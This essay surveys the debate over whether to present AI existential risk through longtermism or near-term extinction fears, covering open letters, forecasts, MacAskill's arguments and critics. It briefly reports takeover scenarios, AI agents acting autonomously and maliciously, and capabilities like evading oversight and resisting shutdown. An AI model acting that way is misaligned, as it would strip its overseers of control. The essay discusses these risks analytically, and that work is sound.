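A longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent all later generations from existing. Alexander thought such cases rarely come up. Nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and most longtermists he knew expected AI to transform or end civilisation within a century, so they were concerned with the same period as everyone else. He cited projects he had seen longtermists fund, including efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars in the next 10 to 30 years. He also compared costs per life saved and concluded that longtermists and others would seldom disagree in practice.

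His examples still show a gap in the argument, because reducing an urgent danger may not be the best use of the next million dollars. The forecaster Eli Lifland had made this objection, arguing that prioritising existential risk over other good causes requires caring about future people. Yglesias answered that "the whole idea of prioritizing here is a little bit fake". He said he could do very little about AI beyond writing an occasional column, which did not stop him from giving 10% of his newsletter's subscription revenue to global health charities. He added that effective altruists' new spending on catastrophic risks had so far come on top of their spending on global health. This is a good answer for a newspaper reader or a columnist, but it is less help to a foundation with a fixed budget or a student choosing a career, and Nanda was writing partly for students.

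### Why the longtermist introduction had become roundabout

Much of this argument was about how to explain AI risk to newcomers. Nanda reasoned that every additional claim is another chance to lose the listener. A newcomer who hears about longtermism first may spend the conversation disputing whether future people count equally, and will still need convincing that AI is dangerous. Alexander thought that talking about existential risk directed people's objections to the question most worth settling, whether everyone might die soon. It also avoided the accusation of neglecting people suffering today. He made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say they are longtermists if longtermism motivates them.

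Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy that tried to bring more people into longtermist work. In *EA and Longtermism*, a memo she wrote in July 2022 for a retreat and published in June 2023, Zabel (2023) complained of the "increasingly awkward and convoluted rhetorical maneuvers" that people like her used to keep "EAs" or "longtermists" as the main label for those who shared their priorities.

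Many of Zabel's colleagues had first joined effective altruism, then accepted arguments about the far future, and only then settled on existential risk. They led new recruits along the same path. This made sense while catastrophe seemed remote or unlikely, because a person who did not care about the far future had much less reason to join. By 2022, many of the same people were mainly worried about technology they thought imminent. Zabel asked whether, if they all woke up with no memory of how they had reached their views and were shown the arguments that existential risks might be close, they would choose effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to recruit others. She guessed that they would find that approach too complicated. She also thought that "longtermism" suggested sustainability and far-off concerns, which was misleading for people who feared something soon.

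Her alternative message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology. She thought this message was more likely to succeed than ten years earlier because AI had visibly improved and more people with good credentials were warning about it. COVID-19 had also made man-made pandemics easier to imagine and damaged confidence that competent institutions were in control. When she published the memo in 2023, she noted that AI progress had become a stronger reason than all the rest.

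The memo also contains evidence against its own proposal. Zabel knew of relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biology who had come to it through that message alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share of those doing valuable work had come through effective altruism. But recruiters had hardly tried anything else, so their record could not show how well the alternative would work. She asked for experiments and a medium-sized shift of effort, and wanted to keep using both terms where they were accurate. Nanda also saw a drawback to the shorter pitch. He noted that a movement that had taught its recruits only about global poverty might never have noticed AI, and that it might miss later problems in the same way if it taught them only about AI.

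Some AI safety researchers disliked the "long-term" label because they did not see existential risk as a distant concern. Andrew Critch, who wrote a research agenda on "human existential safety" with David Krueger, explained in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies* that he had named existential risk explicitly because it was not a far-off concern "that can be procrastinated away". Krueger, later a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, recalled in *Alignment and safety part one* that people used to divide the field into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". He thought these terms implied that existential risk was far off, which had never seemed right to him.

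### The public statements of 2023

The 2022 writers mostly addressed effective altruists and their sympathisers. In spring 2023, two public statements brought similar concerns to a much larger audience.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to agree on shared safety protocols. The letter based its case for urgency on recent events, describing AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and developers as caught in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody can reliably control.

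The letter does not use the word "extinction". It lists dangers ranging from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, several of whom soon objected to the letter. So the signatories addressed present harms and loss of control in one appeal, with the same six-month timetable for both.

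The second was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared that concern. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed by the first day, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories had no obvious connection to longtermism, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. No leader from Meta signed.

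The statement does not mention future generations. It compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already prepare for to protect their own citizens, and this encourages readers to treat AI the same way. That is close to what Nanda and Alexander had recommended. But the statement gives no date or probability. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks listed misuse, misinformation and disempowerment as "immediate AI risks" and separately discussed the threat that "future AIs" could pose to human existence. He compared the moment to the years before COVID-19, when few people were thinking about pandemics, and said it was not too early to set up institutions. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 could sign the statement, as could a committed longtermist acting for the sake of people not yet born. The signatures are good evidence that many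 experts thought the extinction risk deserved attention, but they provide little evidence of how soon those experts expected it.

Some of these appeals still used longer-range language. In a February 2024 letter, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. In September 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

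### From lifetimes to years

By 2024, some people, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, were objecting to the term "long-term" because the danger might be only a few years away. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalled that people had usually measured timelines in decades as late as 2021, but now often estimated fewer than ten years. He proposed abandoning the term because it would only cause confusion when many leading experts expected the danger within the decade.

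Häggström linked the shorter forecasts to a change in method. Newer forecasters relied less on comparisons with the brain, such as Cotra's, and looked directly at what the best AI systems could do, especially whether they could do AI research. He also noticed that forecasts were shorter closer to San Francisco. His "leading experts" were largely people in and around the main AI companies. The much broader group that answered the 2023 survey had still put the date for even odds at 2047 or later, so in 2024 "within years" was the view of a well-informed minority.

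Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expected human extinction if researchers built superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI regards extinction as the likely result unless governments intervene, whereas Nanda asked his readers to accept a 1% chance.

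In September 2026, Anthropic employees brought the claim to a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome could come "in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports all three statements, none of which appeals to future generations.

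Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the one Nanda had thought sufficient. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so each year would carry as much risk as Nanda's minimum for an entire lifetime. The estimate is easy to confuse with figures that are less drastic or measure something else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared it with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but the survey question had no ten-year limit. The typical researcher in that survey gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similarly severe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton's 10–20% for extinction next to a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone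 dies.

Hubinger did not publish a calculation behind his figure. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. It compared Hubinger's reply to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many readers took Hubinger's reply for a public-relations blunder, or for marketing before Anthropic's initial public offering. Others took it as a safety warning, as Nanda might have hoped.

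The comparison with the *next* generation of aircraft is apt because Hubinger was worried about later AI systems that might improve themselves. He judged the risk from existing models to be low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, also described the danger as conditional. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

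## The view that the longtermist label should be kept

In the summer of 2022, William MacAskill replied to Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* in the post's comments and agreed with much of it. He thought that most existential risk came from AI, and that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He still preferred to promote longtermism because he worried about what recruits would do if the facts that had persuaded them changed.

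### Goals and means

MacAskill wanted people to promote what they fundamentally care about, or a weaker version of it, rather than their current means of achieving it. For a longtermist, preventing extinction is a means to a good long-run future. It may be the best means today, but a war, a new technology or better evidence about AI could change that. If so, people who share the goal will switch to a better means, but people who joined only to prevent extinction may not.

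He took two examples from other movements. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to replace beef with chicken, which does not help animals, because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best clean technologies available.

He also advised people to promote the ideas they were least likely to abandon within ten years, which for him meant the weaker version of longtermism. He conceded that others might feel surer that transformative AI is a very big deal and that too few people are thinking about it. This concession limits his rule a good deal. Under the rule, longtermists should speak as longtermists, but people who work on AI safety to save those now alive don't have to.

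Nanda replied that starting with longtermism still only adds a step. He thought very few people would accept the arguments about AI and then choose other work because they didn't care about future generations. He also doubted that gradual changes in society's values would matter much if AI transformed the world within 20 years, unless those changes affected which values developers gave to AGI.

MacAskill wanted to try both ideas and see how each caught on, partly because early message tests had shown no clear advantage for "existential risk". But he described three ways recruiting people through fear of extinction could go wrong.

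### Survival with bad values

If developers learn to make AI do what its controllers want, the controllers could use it to make their own bad values permanent without anyone dying. MacAskill thought that a large share of the future's expected value would be lost in this way, and that a movement built around extinction might overlook this risk.

The neglect he feared did occur. In May 2026 he estimated that effective altruists and AI safety advocates were putting 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into stopping a small group from using AI to seize extreme power. He was commenting on an essay by Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*

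The new wording probably didn't cause most of this gap, though. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), written for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, acknowledges that people motivated by longtermism also neglected the quality of the future while using the label he wanted to keep.

People have also turned out to worry about concentrated power without being longtermists. Hutchinson observes that many people find extreme concentration of power more plausible than extinction, and that concern about it unites a coalition whose members often don't care about the very distant future. MacAskill's prediction is more convincing for topics such as the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space, because fewer people are likely to take these up out of concern for themselves or their children.

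### The case for speeding AI up

MacAskill's second worry was that people who care only about the present generation, once they understood how powerful AI could become, might think mainly of what it could do for them, up to a "digital immortality of bliss". If they thought the risk of misalignment was small by comparison, they would want AI sooner. He noted that this view was already common in Silicon Valley. Bostrom had recognised this logic in *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, a person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people now alive, who will otherwise die within a century or so.

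Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked this out in detail. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

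(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The 97% comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. When Bostrom includes that option, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

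In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. But Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance it models, though that stance might be one component of a more plausible view.

Matthew Barnett, who had shortened his forecast after ChatGPT, is closer to the person MacAskill had in mind. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster development because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people now alive. He would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and a population of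 eight billion give a rough comparison:

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 10 percentage points | 800 million |
| 10 years | 620 million | 1 percentage point | 80 million |

Barnett's estimate for the longer delay is higher, at nearly a billion lives lost. Even 620 million is probably too high, because AI would not save everyone from the day it arrived. Still, on these numbers his two judgements make sense for someone who counts only people alive now. A longtermist could easily prefer the ten-year delay, since the one-point reduction would also protect everyone who might live later.

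So MacAskill correctly predicted how some people would reason. But Barnett knows the longtermist argument well and rejects it. He doubts that anyone can predict the effects of today's policies over billions of years. He also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. A longtermist introduction to AI risk would not have answered any of these points.

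Longtermism may also give people less reason to resist acceleration than MacAskill supposed. Barnett argues that AI systems that killed everyone could then build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be terrible for the eight billion people now alive but would not be the loss of all future intelligent life that Bostrom originally warned about.

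AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) uses a similar observation to attack utilitarians at AI companies. If AI systems can feel far more pleasure than humans, a strict total utilitarian may prefer a universe full of them, even if that meant the end of humanity. Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life from Earth (AI included), from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. The essay's evidence about the companies consists largely of personal ties and quotations, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names want humans to go extinct. Even so, a longtermist who gives AI minds equal weight needs some further reason to want humans to survive.

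### If progress slows

MacAskill also imagined AI progress slowing considerably over the following ten years. In that case, people who had joined because they feared imminent extinction would drift to other things rather than to the next-best longtermist project, and those who had issued the warnings would get a bad reputation.

His ten years run until 2032, and AI has not slowed so far, so the prediction is still untested. Hutchinson described progress in 2026 as "continuous, and medium-fast", quick enough that companies might learn to control very powerful systems before governments could adapt. If AI did slow, keeping the label would only partly protect longtermists. They would still have other work to do, but any who had publicly given short forecasts would look as wrong as everyone else.

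Advocates' reputation has suffered even without a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", which critics called a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. The administration named a philosophical movement as its target, so an association with moral philosophy can also be a liability.

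### What "global catastrophic risk" leaves out

By November 2023, some effective altruist organisations had removed "longtermism" from the names of teams and funds, and were talking more about "global catastrophic risk". Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, described himself as mildly against the change, though he expected it to bring more people and money into work that longtermists valued. He thought the new term hid several things that mattered to longtermists.

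Barnes raised Parfit's distinction between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, as well as the quality of the future after a catastrophe is avoided. Suppose humanity will achieve 1% of its potential if it merely survives. Preventing extinction then raises the value of the future from 0% to 1%, while making the surviving future as good as possible could add another 99 percentage points. Barnes also raised the concern, held by people who prioritize reducing suffering, that preventing a catastrophe could do more harm than good if the future contains more misery than happiness, perhaps because factory farming continues indefinitely.

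Barnes also worried about recruits, but for nearly the opposite reason to MacAskill. If the case for preventing catastrophes depends on longtermism, and longtermism turns out to be false, impartial altruists should switch to causes that help people and animals now. He doubted that people who had gone straight into catastrophe work, without learning to compare causes impartially, would switch.

In reply to Barnes, a commenter called titotal argued, much as Nanda had, that a virus would be unlikely to reach everyone, so catastrophes may be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. Another commenter, Pablo, answered that the relevant comparison was with existential catastrophe, which doesn't require everyone to die. A few thousand survivors would be vulnerable to other dangers for a long time before they recovered. Humans or AI systems deliberately trying to kill everyone might also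 succeed where an ordinary virus would not.

Arepo, who also identifies as a longtermist, thought effective altruists were far too confident that civilisation would recover from a collapse and go on to settle space. If recovery is doubtful, smaller disasters could account for much of the expected loss, and a broader term might correct a bias towards focusing on extinction. Arepo agreed with Barnes about the quality of the future, but thought longtermists had neglected it because it was hard to think about.

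Other replies defended the broader term because people had different reasons for doing the same work. Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher, wrote that she was not a longtermist and that the field needed more people like her. Even someone who cares about only one group has reason to prevent a disaster that would kill most of it. Michael Townsend, a researcher at the donor organisation Giving What We Can, found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people moving away from it. But he said his organisation used "global catastrophic risks" as an umbrella term and would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists. This answers Barnes's objection with respect to the organisation's own choices, but donors could not tell from the name why such projects were included.

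Zabel agreed that some of Barnes's concerns should be taken seriously. She could imagine effective altruists coming to care more about the well-being of digital minds than about preventing misalignment, and the two aims conflicting. Even so, she had moved substantially towards the term "global catastrophic risk" because of shorter AI timelines.

Stephen Clare suggested the phrase "future generations" instead. It would preserve the distinction between catastrophes humanity can recover from and those it cannot, and would connect with environmentalism and indigenous traditions. Of the alternatives in the thread, it keeps the most of what Barnes wanted.

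In 2023, nobody directly answered the objection about suffering. In January 2026, Vasco Grilo pointed out that it applies equally to preventing extinction. If a continued future would be bad on balance, neither the label "existential risk" nor the label "longtermism" makes survival more desirable. The objection is about which futures are worth having, and longtermists disagree about that.

### From extinction to the quality of the future

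That question later became a major subject within longtermism. Forethought divides the ways to improve the long-run future into "Surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "Flourishing", which means making the future better if humanity avoids them. MacAskill illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives will on average be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would then add

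(1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02

of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72

The second gain is 36 times larger. Even raising the average quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

These are gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the difficulty of making progress on flourishing is the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that the two problems have roughly similar priority. He also expects the wider world to give flourishing less attention, because most people already have selfish and moral reasons to prevent a catastrophe that could kill them and their families.

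*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also published by Forethought, argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists who count all generations equally should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. One reason to expect this is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is morally right and act on it. But an immortal dictator might discover it and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of a change of heart.

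The paper imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future permanently 5% worse by restricting freedom and diversity. Its effect has two parts, where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and V is the value of the future if humanity does:

change in expected value = (P<sub>new</sub> − P<sub>old</sub>) × V<sub>old</sub> + P<sub>new</sub> × (V<sub>new</sub> − V<sub>old</sub>)

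= (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.04

Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because the rule is based only on the first part, a gain of 0.01, and leaves out the larger loss in the second. A commenter on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, had once broadly accepted the rule but was unsure whether they or Bostrom would have accepted the paper's much stronger formulation. The commenter also wanted practical guidance on finding better options, not just an argument that they exist.

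Hutchinson, a longtermist, noticed that people who had worked on extinction a decade earlier were now often more concerned about extreme concentration of power. She saw some good reasons for the change. AI systems had turned out to understand human intentions better than many people expected, which made alignment look more promising. Meanwhile, the US government seemed less committed to the separation of powers and unusually opposed to AI safety laws. But she wasn't sure how far to follow her colleagues, because the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent.

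MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that AI takeover would rarely end the long-term future, because AI systems would still spread into space. He gave a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event by then would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, there is perhaps an 80% chance or more that the human species survives past 2100. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny share of an advanced AI's resources, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. Tristan Katz, another commenter, found the arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction quite compelling.

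In February 2026, MacAskill surveyed people at the Existential Security Summit. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as their top priority, just ahead of misaligned AI. Only 16 people responded, and he warned of selection bias. Some of the apparent change may also come from people changing what they call themselves. Jordan Arel, replying to Hutchinson, suggested that those most concerned about extinction had stopped using the word "longtermist", leaving behind a group more interested in the quality of the future.

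Shorter forecasts don't fully explain this change. MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the essays had taken about eight years, so he began them well before GPT-3. The interest was possible because longtermism and extinction risk were always different subjects. A longtermist could consider a permanent, peaceful dictatorship a disaster even if it killed nobody. A pandemic that kills everyone is the worst possible outcome for people now alive, but MacAskill thinks another technological species would probably evolve afterwards. Someone can therefore try to prevent the pandemic without being a longtermist, and a longtermist can decide to focus more on the dictatorship.

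Longtermism does not require AGI to be far away. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the development of AGI as a moment when values and the distribution of power could become effectively permanent. If AGI is only a few years away, longtermists have as little time to influence that outcome as other people have to prevent AI from killing them.

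## The view that short timelines are speculation and the new wording a rebranding

People who wanted to drop the longtermist label and people who wanted to keep it agreed that advanced AI might arrive soon and go very badly. Many critics of the field reject that premise. They regard the short forecasts as guesswork, encouraged by companies with something to sell and by people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. They also object that the warnings come from the same longtermist network with the same funders, so they see "near-term" as a new name for an old priority. And they complain that imagined catastrophes distract from harm AI is already doing. These complaints don't depend on one another, and a few critics make only one.

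### The Stochastic Parrots statement

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made all three complaints in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March 2023, a few days after the pause letter appeared. The letter had cited their "Stochastic Parrots" paper. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, and pointed out that they had proposed such measures themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

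They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to trust ChatGPT's output uncritically and shift responsibility from companies to machines. They called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist organization", generally aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

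"None" is an overstatement, since the letter mentions propaganda and job losses, but the critics were right about its main demand. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not apply to systems already on the market, so the workers who filtered ChatGPT's output would have gained nothing from it.

The link they drew to longtermism is weaker. The letter describes AI laboratories racing one another in "recent months". In a comment quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed that the race was out of control but denied that anyone had developed a "digital mind" or was developing one. She and the signatories therefore disagreed about what the laboratories were building, and a person can take either side without caring about the far future. Another critique of the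 letter, The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, defines longtermism as the belief that AI poses long-term or existential risks, which would include the fear that AI will kill everyone next year.

### Fluent text and expert guesses

The complaint about fluent text is most convincing as an explanation of why forecasts shortened when they did. Barnett, Hinton and Bengio all announced new dates within months of ChatGPT's release. A chatbot that is easy to talk to might shorten people's forecasts more than its abilities justify, especially if they sense a mind behind the text.

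But this can't explain every revision. Cotra shortened her forecast before ChatGPT existed, and Bengio began by looking for the chatbot's failures. The argument for danger also doesn't require a sentient digital mind, because any system that makes and carries out effective plans could do a great deal of harm.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accuse forecasters of "false precision" in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. Tossing a coin many times shows how often it lands heads, whereas polling experts about AGI collects personal judgements about an event with no precedent. They quote two other critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that existential risk from AI has no "reference class", meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency.

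Survey results give some support to the view that short timelines are speculation. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got predicted waiting times twice as long when they asked about timing differently, so nobody should treat such answers as measurements.

Loi and colleagues also criticize how longtermists use such guesses. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of catastrophe by a virtually endless series of future generations, the product outweighs anything that could happen to people now. This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but Nanda and Alexander had already based their arguments only on people now alive, although their probabilities are still guesses.

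There is no historical frequency for AI catastrophe, but there is none for nuclear war between great powers either, and governments still plan for it. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to critics of AI risk, applies a principle from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to take extinction seriously on thin evidence, but it doesn't support any particular date for AGI, and the critics' complaint was partly about dates. The thin evidence also counts against confident predictions that AGI is far away.

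The other main charge from Loi and colleagues is technological determinism. They argue that people who talk about AGI treat the speculative assumption that it will exist as a fixed constraint on policy. Governments then debate how to align superintelligence with human values, and nobody asks citizens whether they want it or which kinds of AI they would prefer. The charge fits Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom they quote as "confident we know how to build AGI". It doesn't fit people who campaign for a pause or a ban, since they would have no reason to campaign if they thought AGI was inevitable. Gebru and colleagues wrote in their statement that the race towards ever larger AI experiments is not a "preordained path", and the signatories of the pause letter must have agreed with that.

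### Marcus and the 2030 deadline

After Coxon's warning in September 2026, several critics replied that the companies were the source of the story. The science writer Philip Ball put this most sharply. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he wrote that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry.

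Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI hype, also rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, but he thinks the fear inside the companies is real. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and treated his account as useful testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He found it terrifying that they had talked themselves into continuing to build something they considered so dangerous. But he doesn't think their technical expertise qualifies them to predict how the rest of the world would respond.

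Marcus objects to the last step of the argument, from superintelligence to human extinction. He expects superintelligence eventually, but doubts that machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon. Even if someone grants both superintelligence and a motive, and ignores the possibility of unplugging the machines, he thinks they still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do it well. He praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of the extinction weak.

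Marcus rejects the short deadline but still wants governments to act soon on AI. In a 2023 interview carried by TRENDS MENA, he said he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete, although he had just asked the US Senate for a national or international agency to govern AI. Three years later, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account "disconcerting (and plausible)" but disagreed about the timing. He worries about harms AI is already causing and about the power that OpenAI and Anthropic have accumulated.

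Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, was harsher about the probabilities, comparing them to late-night talk in a student dormitory because nobody has a framework for assigning them. But he thought that fellow critics who dismissed the warnings as corporate scaremongering were accepting their own assumptions too easily.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) makes only the complaint about evidence, not the one about rebranding. He accepts that machines could become better than the best humans at almost everything, and says he is not arguing for faster development. He objects that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on misaligned superintelligence but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. His main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo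 and others, in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh replies that, unlike in chess, the cleverer side does not always win in the physical world. He argues that a machine civilisation would have to move vast amounts of material around the globe, which takes a long time, and prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

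This is a strong objection to the claim that AI will kill *everyone* within four years, but a weaker one to the fear that AI will take control, since a takeover might leave most people alive and require moving far less material. The evidence on loss of control is mixed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The same article describes recent AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, which is at least a reason to keep checking whether the finding still holds.

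### "TESCREAL" and the money

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, have gone furthest in tying the warnings to an ideology. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason.

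In their 2024 article on the "TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people make systems that harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to give up on AGI and work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They also caution that not everyone associated with the bundle's ideologies holds all the beliefs in question, a caveat repeated in a summary by Globaia.

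If they are right, it makes little difference whether a safety advocate says "long-term" or "near-term", because the people warning about AGI and the people building it are part of the same project. Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had promoted AGI as something that would save humanity, billionaires had believed them and funded it, and the longtermists had then panicked at how fast it was advancing. Some evidence supports this history. The Star's *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky, the most prominent person predicting human extinction from AI, with helping to get OpenAI funded.

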